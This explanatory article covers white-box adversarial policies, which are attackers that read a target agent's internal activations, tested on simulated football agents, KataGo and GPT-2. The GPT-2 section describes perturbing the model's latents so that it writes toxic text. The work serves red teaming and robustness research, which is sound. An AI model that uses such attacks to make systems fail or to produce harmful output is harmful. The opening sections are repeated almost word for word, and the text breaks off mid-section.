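# White-box adversarial policies: attacking AI agents and language models by reading their internal state

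## What is a white-box adversarial policy, and how is one trained?

A white-box adversarial policy is an AI agent that reads another agent's internal computations and learns to make that agent fail. It is mainly useful for testing, because making an agent fail on purpose shows its developer where it is weak. The method comes from *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* by Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022, revised 2023). Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. The paper tests the method on agents that play simulated football and on GPT-2, an early language model, and examines whether training against such an attacker makes an agent more robust.

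The football agents learn by reinforcement learning, a formalised kind of trial and error. In each round, called a timestep, an agent observes the state of its environment (say, where the players and the ball are), chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here it is a neural network that takes the state and returns a probability for each available action. The network usually has a second output, the value estimate V, which is the agent's prediction of the total reward it will collect from the current state onwards. Later rewards count for less in this total, because a reward k timesteps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one.

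Casper and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that uses both outputs. After the agent plays for a batch of timesteps, PPO compares the reward that followed each action with the value estimate. The difference measures how much better or worse the action turned out than predicted. PPO then makes actions that beat the prediction more probable and the others less so. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move the new policy far from the old one in a single step. An agent with a poor value estimate learns slowly, because the comparison can't separate good actions from lucky situations.

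### Attacking an agent through its environment

Ordinary adversarial policies need only this machinery. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took agents that other researchers had trained to control humanoid robots in a physics simulator. They froze these agents, which kept acting but stopped learning, and then used PPO to train an opponent whose reward was positive when it won and negative when it lost or drew. The frozen agent is the target (called the "victim" in the 2019 paper and in the first version of Casper's paper). Because the target no longer changes, the two-player game becomes a one-player problem in which the target is part of the environment that the attacker has to learn about.

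In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the floor and lay in contorted positions, and the runner responded with bad moves. The attackers trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as the targets.

The adversarial blocker won because of what the runner saw, not because it was good at blocking. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a masked runner, which always saw its opponent in a typical starting position wherever the opponent really was. Against a normal blocker, masking made the runner worse, and it lost 78% of games instead of 47%. Against the adversary, the masked runner did better than the unmasked one. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that did nothing won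 less than 1% of the time. When the researchers recorded the activations inside the targets' networks, they found that adversaries produced patterns quite unlike those produced by normal opponents. The attacker in this set-up cannot see these activations because it has only black-box access.

Adversarial policies are trained by trial and error because the much faster attacks used on image classifiers don't suit an attacker that only shares an environment with its target. The standard attack on a classifier holds the network's weights fixed, computes how the classification error changes with each pixel (the gradient), and nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the error. This requires that the attacker can set the input directly and that every operation from the input to the failure is differentiable. In a shared environment, the attacker can't set the target's input directly.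 Gleave and colleagues point out that pedestrians can step in front of a self-driving car's camera, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The attacker's actions also affect the target through the environment, which returns a new state and a reward but no derivative. Researchers have used gradients to attack reinforcement learners by tampering with their observations, but this requires write access to the target's inputs and a way to work out which action would hurt the target at each timestep, which is hard in a complex game.

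Casper and colleagues liken training a black-box adversarial policy to searching through a classifier's possible inputs without gradients. To partly make up for the missing gradients, they let the attacker observe the target's internal state along with the state of the game. The attacker still learns by trial and error. "White-box" therefore means something weaker here than it does for attacks on image classifiers, because the attacker reads the target's activations but does not differentiate through its weights.

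### The method step by step

The formal setting is a two-player decision process with seven parts:

(S, {A_adv, A_tgt}, T, d_0, {r_adv, r_tgt}, γ, m)

S is the set of states. A_adv and A_tgt are the actions open to the adversary and the target. T gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both players' actions, and d_0 gives the probabilities of the starting states. The two reward functions are r_adv and r_tgt, with the assumption that r_adv ≈ −r_tgt, so that what hurts the target pays the adversary. All this is standard. The addition is m, a feature extractor, which maps each state to a vector of numbers from inside the target's network. Writing m_t for m(s_t), the adversary's policy and value function are

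π_adv(s_t) = f(s_t, m_t)

V_adv(s_t) = g(s_t, m_t) ≈ −V_tgt(s_t)

A black-box adversary is the special case in which m_t is empty. Both kinds of attacker can use the same training algorithm and reward, so comparing them can isolate the effect of m_t.

Training starts with an already trained target, whose weights never change, and an untrained adversary. At each timestep t, both receive the state s_t. The training program runs the target's network on s_t, copies out the vector m_t and passes it to the adversary, which draws its action from f(s_t, m_t). The target draws its action from its own policy. The environment takes both actions and returns the next state and the rewards. After a batch of timesteps, PPO updates the adversary's weights. This process repeats for a set number of rounds.

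The football adversaries have large networks, in which convolutional layers process an image of the pitch and fully connected layers then compute an action and a value. Casper and colleagues feed the vector m_t into the first and last fully connected layers. Feeding it into the first lets the network learn complicated functions of m_t and the features extracted from the image. At the last layer, m_t is one step from the output, so the network can learn simple relations quickly. The main relation they had in mind was that the adversary's value should be about the negative of the target's, which the last layer can represent with a single weight of about −1. In small networks, they feed m_t in only at the input, to save computation.

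The adversary already sees s_t, and m_t is a function of s_t, so m_t contains no information about the game that the adversary lacks. With enough experience, a black-box adversary could learn to predict from the state what the target is about to do. A white-box adversary doesn't have to learn this, so the benefit should appear first as faster learning. Only experiments can show whether a black-box adversary catches up within a practical amount of training (in football, it had not after 50 million timesteps). This reasoning may not hold for targets with memory. Several of the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had recurrent networks, whose internal state depends on earlier observations as well as the current one, so m_t could give the adversary information that the current state alone does not.

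### Action probabilities, value estimate and latents

The vector m_t can hold the target's action distribution, its value estimate, its latent activations, or any combination of these.

The action distribution helps the adversary predict the target's next action. Without it, the adversary would have to guess, because both players act at the same moment. Casper's (2021) Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a penalty kick, where a kicker who can anticipate which way the goalkeeper will go knows where to shoot. The adversary sees only the probabilities, not the action the target draws from them, but this matters little if the target plays almost deterministically.

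The value estimate serves mainly to speed up learning. The adversary needs a value function of its own for PPO to work well, and in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the target has already done the job. Suppose a goal is worth +1 to the side that scores and −1 to the other, with γ = 0.9. The target is about to shoot and will score with probability 0.7. If it misses, the adversary breaks away and scores one timestep later with probability 0.5, and then the game ends. The two values are

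V_tgt = 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.565

V_adv = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.565

Every reward is added to both the target's and the adversary's sums, with opposite signs, so an adversary that can read a value of 0.565 from the target can calculate its own value, −0.565, by changing the sign.

In the football experiments the relation holds only approximately, for two reasons. One is that the reward is not zero-sum, as Casper notes in the thesis. Besides its reward for goals, an agent earns 0.1 each time it advances the ball a tenth of the way down the field, and its opponent loses nothing. If the breakaway in the example carries the ball that far, whether or not it ends in a goal, V_adv rises to −0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.538, while V_tgt stays at 0.565.

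I think the other reason is more serious for an attack, because it concerns what the target is estimating.

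## What is a white-box adversarial policy, and how is one trained?

A white-box adversarial policy is an AI agent that learns to make another AI agent fail and reads that agent's internal computations as it does so. Its main use is in red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. The method comes from *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023), which tests it on agents that play simulated football and on GPT-2, an early language model. The paper also examines whether training against such an attacker makes an agent more robust.

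The football agents learn by reinforcement learning, a formalised kind of trial and error. In each timestep, an agent observes the state of its environment (say, where the players and the ball are), chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the state and returns a probability for each available action. The network also outputs a value estimate, V, which is the agent's prediction of the total reward it will collect from the present state onwards. Later rewards count for less in this total, because a reward k timesteps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one.

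Casper and colleagues trained these agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that uses both outputs. After the agent plays for a batch of timesteps, PPO compares the reward that followed each action with the agent's value estimate. The difference measures how much better or worse the action turned out than the agent predicted. PPO then makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and the others less probable. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move the new policy far from the old one in a single step. An agent with a poor value estimate learns slowly because it cannot distinguish a good action from a situation that was already favorable.

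### Attacking an agent through its environment

Ordinary adversarial policies can be trained with these methods alone. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took agents that other researchers had trained to control humanoid robots in a physics simulator. They froze these agents, which kept acting but stopped learning, and used PPO to train an opponent, rewarding it for winning and penalizing it for losing or drawing. The frozen agent is the target (called the "victim" in the 2019 paper and the first version of Casper's paper). Because the target no longer changes, the two-player game becomes a one-player problem in which the target is part of the environment that the attacker has to learn about.

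In one of the games, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the floor and lay in contorted positions, and the runner responded with bad moves. The adversarial policies trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as their targets.

The adversarial blocker won because of what the runner saw, not because it was good at blocking. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a masked runner, which always saw its opponent in a typical starting position, wherever the opponent really was. Against a normal blocker, the masked runner did worse than an unmasked one, as expected, losing 78% of games instead of 47%. Against the adversary, it did better. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to win, since a blocker that did nothing won less than 1% of the time.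 The researchers also recorded the activations inside the targets' networks and found that adversaries produced patterns quite unlike those that normal opponents produced. An attacker with black-box access cannot use these patterns, because they see only the target's outward behaviour.

Adversarial policies are trained by trial and error because an attacker that only shares an environment with its target cannot use the much faster attacks that exist for image classifiers. The standard attack on a classifier holds the network's weights fixed, computes how the classification error changes with each pixel (the gradient), and nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the error. This requires direct control of the input and an unbroken chain of differentiable operations from the input to the failure. An attacker in a shared environment has neither. As Gleave and colleagues point out,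 pedestrians can step in front of a self-driving car's camera, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The attacker's actions also reach the target only through the environment, which returns a new state and a reward but no derivative. Researchers have used gradients to attack reinforcement learners by tampering with their observations, but that requires write access to the target's inputs and a way to work out which action would hurt the target at each timestep, which is hard in a complex game.

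Casper and colleagues compare training a black-box adversarial policy to searching through a classifier's possible inputs without gradients. In their white-box version, the attacker still learns by trial and error, but it observes the target's internal state as well as the state of the game. This is a weaker sense of "white-box" than the one used for attacks on image classifiers, because the attacker reads the target's activations but does not differentiate through the target's weights.

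### The method step by step

The formal setting is a two-player decision process with seven parts:

(S, {A_adv, A_tgt}, T, d_0, {r_adv, r_tgt}, γ, m)

S is the set of states. A_adv and A_tgt are the actions open to the adversary and the target. T gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both players' actions, and d_0 gives the probabilities of the starting states. The two reward functions are r_adv and r_tgt, with the assumption that r_adv ≈ −r_tgt, so that what hurts the target pays the adversary. All this is standard. The addition is m, a feature extractor, which maps each state to a vector of numbers from inside the target's network. Writing m_t for m(s_t), the adversary's policy and value function are

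π_adv(s_t) = f(s_t, m_t)

V_adv(s_t) = g(s_t, m_t) ≈ −V_tgt(s_t)

A black-box adversary is the special case in which m_t is empty. Both kinds of attacker can use the same training algorithm and reward, so comparing them can isolate the effect of m_t.

Training starts with a trained target, whose weights stay fixed, and an untrained adversary. At timestep t, both receive the state s_t. The training program runs the target's network on s_t, extracts the vector m_t, and passes it to the adversary, which draws its action from f(s_t, m_t). The target draws its action from its own policy. The environment takes both actions and returns the next state and the rewards. After each batch of timesteps, PPO updates the adversary's weights. This process repeats for a set number of rounds.

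The football adversaries have large networks, in which convolutional layers process a picture of the pitch and fully connected layers then produce an action and a value. The vector m_t enters at both the first and the last fully connected layer. Adding it at the first lets the network learn complicated functions of m_t and the features extracted from the pitch. Adding it at the last lets the network learn simple relations quickly, because only one layer separates m_t from the output. Casper and colleagues particularly wanted the network to learn that the adversary's value should be about the negative of the target's, which the last layer can represent with a single weight of about −1. In small networks, they feed m_t in only once, at the input, to save computation.

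The adversary already sees s_t, and m_t is a function of s_t, so m_t contains no information about the game that the adversary lacks. Given enough experience, a black-box adversary could learn to predict the target's next action from the state. An adversary with white-box access doesn't have to learn this, so the benefit should appear first as faster learning. Whether a black-box adversary catches up within a practical amount of training is an empirical question; in football, it had not after 50 million timesteps. If the target has memory, m_t could give the adversary information that the current state alone does not. Several of the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had recurrent networks, whose internal state depends on earlier observations as well as the current one.

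### Action probabilities, value estimate and latents

The vector m_t can hold the target's action distribution, its value estimate, its latent activations (the numbers its inner layers compute), or a combination of these.

The action distribution helps the adversary predict what the target is about to do. Both players act at the same moment, so an ordinary adversary must guess. Casper (2021), in his Harvard bachelor's thesis *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a kicker who can anticipate whether the goalkeeper will go left or right and so knows where to shoot. The adversary sees the probabilities and not the action the target draws from them, but the difference is small when the target plays almost deterministically.

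The value estimate serves mainly to speed up learning. The adversary needs a value function of its own for PPO to work well, and in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the target has already done the job. Suppose a goal is worth +1 to the side that scores and −1 to the other, with γ = 0.9. The target is about to shoot and will score with probability 0.7. If it misses, the adversary breaks away and scores one timestep later with probability 0.5, and then the game ends. The two values are

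V_tgt = 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.565

V_adv = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.565

Each reward counts toward both the adversary's and the target's totals, but with opposite signs, so an adversary that reads a value of 0.565 from the target can calculate its own value as −0.565.

In the football experiments the relation holds only approximately because, as Casper notes in the thesis, the reward is not zero-sum. In addition to its reward for goals, an agent receives 0.1 each time it advances the ball a tenth of the way down the field, and its opponent loses nothing. If the breakaway in the example carries the ball a tenth of the way down the field, whether or not it ends in a goal, V_adv rises to −0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.538, while V_tgt stays at 0.565.

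A bigger gap can come from the target's history. The target's true expected reward against this adversary is 0.565, but the adversary reads an estimate that the target learned against other opponents. If those opponents scored from only one breakaway in ten, the target's network will output about 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.673. This error grows as the attack improves, because an adversarial policy steers towards situations in which the target does worse than its past games would suggest. Casper argues that a biased estimate does little harm as long as it is not noisy, since the adversary's network can learn the correction from experience. He also mentions that the adversary can use a low value estimate tactically, as a sign that the target is vulnerable and it is a good moment to attack. The adversary can't use value estimates at all if the target has no value network, which is true of many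 systems that are not reinforcement learners.

The latents serve a broader purpose, giving the adversary rich information about how the target represents the state. In football, Casper and colleagues took them from the last hidden layer, from which the target computes both its action probabilities and its value. An adversary given only the latents would therefore need to learn just one more layer to compute the other two signals.

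### Who could use such an attack?

Casper and colleagues count any policy as adversarial if it is good at making the target fail, even if it is easy to detect or also works against other targets. Their threat model, the account of what an attacker can and cannot do, differs from earlier work in two ways. The attacker has more access, seeing the target's internal state at every timestep in time to use it in that same timestep. But the attacker may also be restricted to a limited number of training timesteps, because experience is expensive or because the developer caps access.

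Few real attackers both face the cap and see the target's activations. An outsider using the developer's interface faces the cap but can't see the activations. Someone who holds the weights can see everything and run as many copies of the target as they can pay for. The closest match is a developer whose agent works in a setting where trials are slow or expensive, such as a robot in a laboratory. The workshop version of the paper, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, already describes a developer looking for flaws as the more realistic user in safety-critical settings.

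The final version derives what it calls a defender's advantage from this. Developers have white-box access to their own systems and attackers generally do not, so a method that depends on such access should help people repair a system more than it helps people break it. The claim is also supported by how the trained adversary works. It computes f(s_t, m_t), so it needs m_t during the attack as well as during training. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the copy alongside the real target, but the copy will produce the right activations only if the attacker also knows what the target is observing at that moment. Getting those observations may be easy in a video game, but it is not easy when they come from a car's camera feed.

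The advantage lasts only as long as the weights stay private. If a developer publishes a model's trained weights for download, making it an open-weight model, anyone can read the same activations as the developer and train against the model for as long as they like without the developer seeing. Anyone who has stolen the weights can do the same. The developer may still find a flaw first, but cannot repair the copies that other people have already downloaded.

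Casper and colleagues mention open source as a route to access, but their example is wrong. They write that Tesla had to open-source its Autopilot self-driving system in 2019 because of the licences on software it used, and that this let a lab at the Chinese company Tencent red team it easily. According to MyBroadband's *Tesla releases source code* (2018), Tesla published kernel sources and the material for building its Autopilot platform's system image, but kept the Autopilot software itself closed. In 2023 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces the licence in question, was still objecting that neither the safety regulator nor the public had the right to review Tesla's actual software.

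### From a thesis baseline to a method

White-box access began as what Casper called an incidental contribution of his May 2021 thesis, which was mainly about attackers without it. To train adversaries that need few games against the real target, he replaced access with a model of the target learned from recordings of its ordinary play. He tried two ways of building this model. In GAIL-RL, an imitator earns reward for playing well and for fooling a second network trained to distinguish its actions from the target's. The imitator's value estimate then stands in for the target's. In BAQE-RL, the second network itself contains an estimate of how much reward each possible action would bring the target. The adversary received the outputs of these models as extra observations, just as it would later receive m_t. For comparison, Casper also trained white-box adversaries, which saw the target's real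 action probabilities and value estimate.

The evidence was weak because each agent took days to train, so every condition had only two runs. The GAIL-RL imitators agreed with the target's most likely action 67% of the time, and the BAQE-RL imitators 36% and 27% of the time. Yet over five million timesteps of training, Casper saw some evidence of a benefit from BAQE-RL and from real access, and less from GAIL-RL. It is odd that the worse imitators appeared to help more, and with two runs this may well be noise. The targets were also weak players, beating untrained agents by only about three points a game. Adversaries trained against one target did about as well against the other, which suggests that they had learned to play decent football and needed little information about their particular opponent. If so, even a perfect model of the target would not help much.

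By October 2022 the project no longer used the learned models. In an author's note for Effective Thesis, a service that advises students on research topics, Casper wrote that he had tried them and that the results "were not strong". This gives some support to the defender's advantage, because if an imitation built from public recordings had worked as well as the real activations, keeping the weights private would have protected nobody. The support is limited, though, because the published evidence comes from two runs against weak targets, and better imitation methods could give stronger results.

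Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gabriel Kreiman made white-box access the subject of a preprint in September 2022. A workshop on AI safety published a version in February 2023. A June 2023 version added Taylor Killian as an author and included the attack on GPT-2, and the final version followed in October under its present title. The workshop version reports that training against white-box adversaries makes agents more robust, but the final version finds no clear gain over training against ordinary adversaries. The football results are the same in both.

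## How much did reading the target's state help in simulated football?

Reading the target's internal state made attackers learn much faster. After 5 million timesteps of training, attackers that saw the target's latents played as well as black-box attackers did after 50 million, and they were still ahead when training ended. The reason is less clear, because latents can reveal how one particular target plays but also give the attacker a trained player's representation of the pitch, which would help against any opponent.

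### The experiment and its results

Casper and colleagues used Google Research Football, a simulator in which two agents each run a team of eleven. According to Casper's thesis, an agent controls one player at a time and can switch between players, while simple rules move the rest. A game lasts 3,000 timesteps, or five minutes of play. The agent receives the pitch as a grid of 72 by 96 pixels with four channels, which show the positions of the left team, the right team, the ball and the active player. It gets the latest four frames, 110,592 numbers in all, because a single frame would not show which way anything is moving. It picks one of 19 actions, such as moving in one of eight directions, passing, shooting or sprinting. A goal gives a reward of 1 to the side that scores and −1 to the other, on top of the small reward for advancing the ball.

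Casper and colleagues trained 20 targets for 50 million timesteps each. For the first half of training, a target played against a rule-based bot and earned a bonus for entropy (variety in its choice of actions) to encourage it to explore. For the second half, it played against an agent from the first stage, and a penalty for entropy pushed it towards more predictable play. They found that this made the adversaries behave more consistently. It probably also made the action signal more useful, so white-box access might help less against a target that randomises.

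They then trained four kinds of attacker against these targets, again for 50 million timesteps each. The attackers differed only in what they could read from the target's network. For each white-box attacker, the table gives the p value, which is the probability of seeing at least as large an advantage over the black-box attacker if reading the target's network made no difference.

| Attacker | What it reads from the target | One-sided p value |
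|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Nothing | (comparison group) |
| Action and value | 19 action probabilities and the value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Latent | Activations of the last hidden layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

Running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the standard (Bonferroni) correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, giving 0.0167. All three results pass. The weakest would pass even as a two-sided test, which doubles its p value to 0.0128. Casper and colleagues don't say when in training they compared the scores, which leaves some room for choosing a favourable point. But they report that the white-box attackers learned faster at the start and finished with higher scores.

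The latent and full attackers matched the black-box attacker's final performance after a tenth of the training, or about 1,700 games instead of 17,000. Reading the latents adds little computation, because the target has to compute them anyway to act. The shorter training would matter most for a physical system. A robot that acts ten times a second would need about two months of continuous operation for 50 million timesteps, and about six days for 5 million. Six days is still a long time to run a robot against an attacker, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may need many timesteps.

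The paper also describes the white-box attackers as having higher "asymptotic" performance, meaning the level at which learning flattens out. The experiment only supports the claim that these attackers were better after 50 million timesteps. A black-box attacker might close some of the gap with more training.

### Why did access help?

Since m_t contains nothing about the game that the attacker couldn't work out for itself, white-box access can help only by reducing what the attacker has to learn.

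One possibility is that the attacker no longer has to learn how to interpret its observations. A black-box attacker starts with random weights and must learn, from rewards alone, how to turn 110,592 input numbers into something useful, such as whether a defender can reach the ball. The target has already learned such features over 50 million timesteps of training, and an attacker that reads its last hidden layer gets them ready-made. These features would help the attacker play football against any opponent. The other possibility is that the attacker no longer has to learn how this particular target behaves, because m_t shows what the target is about to do and its estimate of how well it will do.

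The action-and-value attacker did worse than the latent attacker, which suggests that general football features account for part of the gain from reading the latents. The action probabilities and value estimate contain no information that the latents lack, but they are the most convenient form for predicting the target's next move. If prediction were all that mattered, the action-and-value attacker should have learned at least as fast as the latent attacker. General features are unlikely to account for all of the gain, because the action-and-value attacker still beat the black-box attacker, and its 20 numbers contain little information about the layout of the pitch. Even this is uncertain, since one of the 20 is the value estimate, a trained player's judgement of how the game is going. Casper and colleagues report no test comparing the white-box attackers with each other, and they always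 supplied action and value together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

An early advantage could also last, because in reinforcement learning an agent's behaviour determines what experience it collects. An attacker that soon learns to win the ball will spend more of its training in front of goal than a slower learner that keeps losing possession. This could explain why black-box attackers were still behind after 50 million timesteps.

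Two further controls would help separate these explanations, and Casper and colleagues report neither. One is to train an attacker against one target while giving it the latents of another. This would be easy, since they already had 20 trained targets and could run a second target's network on the same frames. If the attacker learned just as fast from the wrong agent's latents, the gain would come mostly from general football skill. If it did no better than a black-box attacker, the gain would come from knowledge of the particular target. However, agents trained in the same way may play alike, in which case the wrong latents would still help predict the right target. The researchers could check this by measuring how often two targets choose the same action in the same situation.

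The other control is to give m_t only to the part of the attacker's network that estimates value, which PPO uses only during training. In the football experiment, m_t fed layers used both to estimate value and to choose actions. If an attacker with m_t only in its value network learned just as fast, it would need white-box access only during training. That would weaken the defender's advantage described earlier, which depends partly on the attacker needing the target's activations during the attack.

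### Did the attackers exploit their targets or just play well?

The black-box attackers in Casper's thesis may have won through general skill. They trained for 15 million timesteps against targets that had trained for 20 million, and won by averages of 10.8 and 11.9 points a game. They did about as well against each other's targets, so Casper warned that knowledge of a particular weak target may add little.

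The large benefit in the later experiment doesn't show that its attackers fitted themselves to their targets. Attackers that read latents could have gained from the general features that latents also contain. The benefit is somewhat better evidence of fitting for the action-and-value attacker, but that attacker gained the least.

The later targets seem to have been harder to beat. They trained for two and a half times as long, and the attackers' learning curves in the workshop version by Casper and colleagues lie on a scale from −8 to 2 net points a game, far below the margins in the thesis. But a stronger target can still lose to a better all-round player. Neither version reports the swap test from the thesis, and according to the final version, an adversary need not be specific to its target. The later work therefore makes the warning less pressing but doesn't refute it. This matters for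 red teaming because a developer learns more from an attack that exposes a particular flaw than from a loss to a better player.

The swap test also needs a small change for attackers that read latents. A given neuron represents different things in different networks, so an attacker moved to a new target might fail only because it never learned to interpret that target's latents. To avoid this, the original target's network keeps running, and the attacker reads its latents while the new target plays.

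### Evidence from Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) provide a clearer test of exploitation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacker beat versions of KataGo that are stronger than human professionals, but lost to human amateurs. An attacker that won through general skill would not lose to players its target can beat. A football version of this test could use the rule-based bot as the third player, checking whether it loses to the target but beats the attacker.

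The human games have one weakness as evidence, which is that the attacker chooses its moves by simulating its opponent, and it simulated the human as if he were KataGo. On the *Human games* page of the project's website, the team acknowledges this but predicts that the attacker would have lost even with an accurate model of him, because it also transferred poorly between versions of KataGo.

Wang and colleagues call their access gray-box, meaning that the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see the weights. Like the football agents, KataGo's network outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. KataGo normally combines the network with a search that explores possible continuations before each move. The attacker runs its own search, using its own network for its moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's moves. This goes further than reading the action signal in football,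 because the attacker can see how the target would respond in positions that haven't arisen yet.

One result shows how much knowing the target helped an attacker. The team's first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the attacker then passed too and won on points. It had trained only against KataGo without search, but the team also tested it against KataGo with a very small search of eight visits (search steps) per move. The attacker won 88% of games when it simulated that search exactly, and 15% when it modelled KataGo as not searching. Its trained network was the same in both cases, so general skill can't explain the difference, though the exact simulation used up to eight times as much computation.

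Accurately predicting the target's next move mattered much less for a stronger attack. The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, although it still assumed that KataGo was not searching. Simulating KataGo exactly did not improve this attacker in tests up to 128 visits. The pass trick seems to depend on one precise mistake that a little search can prevent, while the ring attack exploits a weakness that remains even with a lot of search. If so, the benefit of knowing a target's next move depends on which flaw the attack exploits, and an average over 20 football targets could hide large differences between them.

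The ring attack also shows how a target's value estimate can mislead an attacker. For most of a losing game, KataGo predicted that it would win with more than 99% confidence, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture. An attacker that took its own value to be the negative of KataGo's would have rated its best strategy as nearly hopeless until the very end. Wang and colleagues' attacker had learned its own value estimate, which changed more slowly and was less confident. KataGo's latents looked more promising, since the team found clear differences in a few channels at one layer when they compared ring positions with almost identical positions without a ring. They did not feed these activations to the attacker, so we don't know whether it could have used them to find the flaw sooner.

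Once someone has found a flaw, exploiting it may require no access to the target's internals. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy from the attacker's game records, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. The attacking program did poorly against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, perhaps partly because it was still simulating KataGo. The expert's success suggests that the defender's advantage is weaker for flaws that a person can understand and describe, because an outsider can use them without seeing inside the target.

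### Later attacks assume less access

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) classifies Casper's method as an "augmented adversarial policy", meaning a policy that learns to attack by trial and error but also has white-box access to the target. It places the method among attacks that change how the environment responds to the target, rather than those that tamper with what the target observes. A revised version of the survey, which covers work from 2025, describes no other method classified this way. The revised version also lists a gradient computation among the method's requirements at each step of an attack, which appears to be a mistake, since the attacker only reads activations.

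Two attacks from 2025 assume less access. One of them, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), gives its attacker no view of the target's architecture, weights or gradients, but lets it see what the target observes. The attacker trains its own model of how the target responds, using these observations and the target's actions. At critical moments, it earns extra reward for small changes to the target's observations that produce large changes in the target's behaviour. This revives the idea behind the learned models in Casper's thesis, which his project later dropped. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier adversarial policies, but they also used language models to design the attacker's rewards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the learned model alone.

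Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume even less. Their attackers take no part in the target's task, see only part of the environment, and don't know the target's rewards. They use what they can see to estimate how much harm or delay they cause. The attackers cut the targets' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios.

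Both papers focus on outsiders, for whom white-box access is usually unrealistic, so neither tests whether that access would help a developer find flaws faster. Neither the papers nor the survey reports a replication of the football experiment, and the only evidence for the tenfold speed-up is still one team's results in one game.

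## Did it help against a language model, and what does that say about audits?

Against GPT-2, attackers that read the model's latents learned faster at first but ended up no better than those that didn't. This is a weaker result than the one in football. It also provides little evidence about audits, because even the "black-box" attackers in this experiment could change the model's internal computations. The case for giving auditors white-box access rests mostly on later research, which has mixed results.

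### The attack on GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Casper and colleagues tried to make its smallest version, which has 117 million parameters, produce toxic text. Their attacker alters the latents that GPT-2 computes while processing a prompt, but does not write the prompt itself.

Each episode lasts a single timestep. GPT-2 first writes ten tokens undisturbed, and these become the prompt p. A separate encoder network turns the prompt into a vector of 768 numbers, e(p), which every attacker sees. White-box attackers also see ℓ, the 768 numbers that GPT-2 computes at its fourth layer for the prompt's last token. The attacker outputs a perturbation δ, again 768 numbers long, which changes the fourth-layer latents of the ten prompt tokens. GPT-2 carries on from the altered latents and writes a continuation c of 15 tokens. Finally,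 a classifier R, trained to recognise toxic comments, scores the continuation, and the score is the attacker's reward:

δ ~ π_adv(e(p), ℓ)

c ~ π_tgt(p, δ)

r = R(c)

As in football, black-box attackers don't receive ℓ, and PPO trains the attacker while the target's weights stay fixed. Each episode lasts one step, so there is no future reward to discount, and the attacker's value function only needs to predict how toxic the continuation will be.

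Casper and colleagues used reinforcement learning because GPT-2 picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and a gradient can't pass through a random pick. Their conclusion that gradient-based latent attacks are impossible against text generators is too strong. An attacker can choose a harmful text in advance and use gradients to find latents that make it more probable, which requires no sampling. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that the attacker needs only a score for whatever the model writes.

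Casper and colleagues trained nine white-box and nine black-box attackers for 150,000 timesteps each. At 90,000 timesteps the white-box attackers were ahead, with a one-sided p value of 0.00193. By the end the two groups scored about the same, and the team calls the improvement modest.

The researchers don't say why they tested at 90,000 timesteps. If they chose that point because the gap looked large there, the p value is too small. The lead is probably still statistically significant, though. If they had compared the groups every 10,000 timesteps and reported the best of the 15 results, the Bonferroni correction would raise the p value to 0.029, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The practical benefit is harder to defend, because an episode takes 25 tokens and a whole training run takes under four million, which requires little compute for so small a model. Faster learning would matter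 more against a large model that writes long answers.

### Why was the gain so small?

One might have expected access to the target's internal state to help more against GPT-2 than in football. The football attackers already saw the whole state of the game, while the GPT-2 attackers saw only another network's summary of the prompt. GPT-2's latents could have supplied information that the summary left out.

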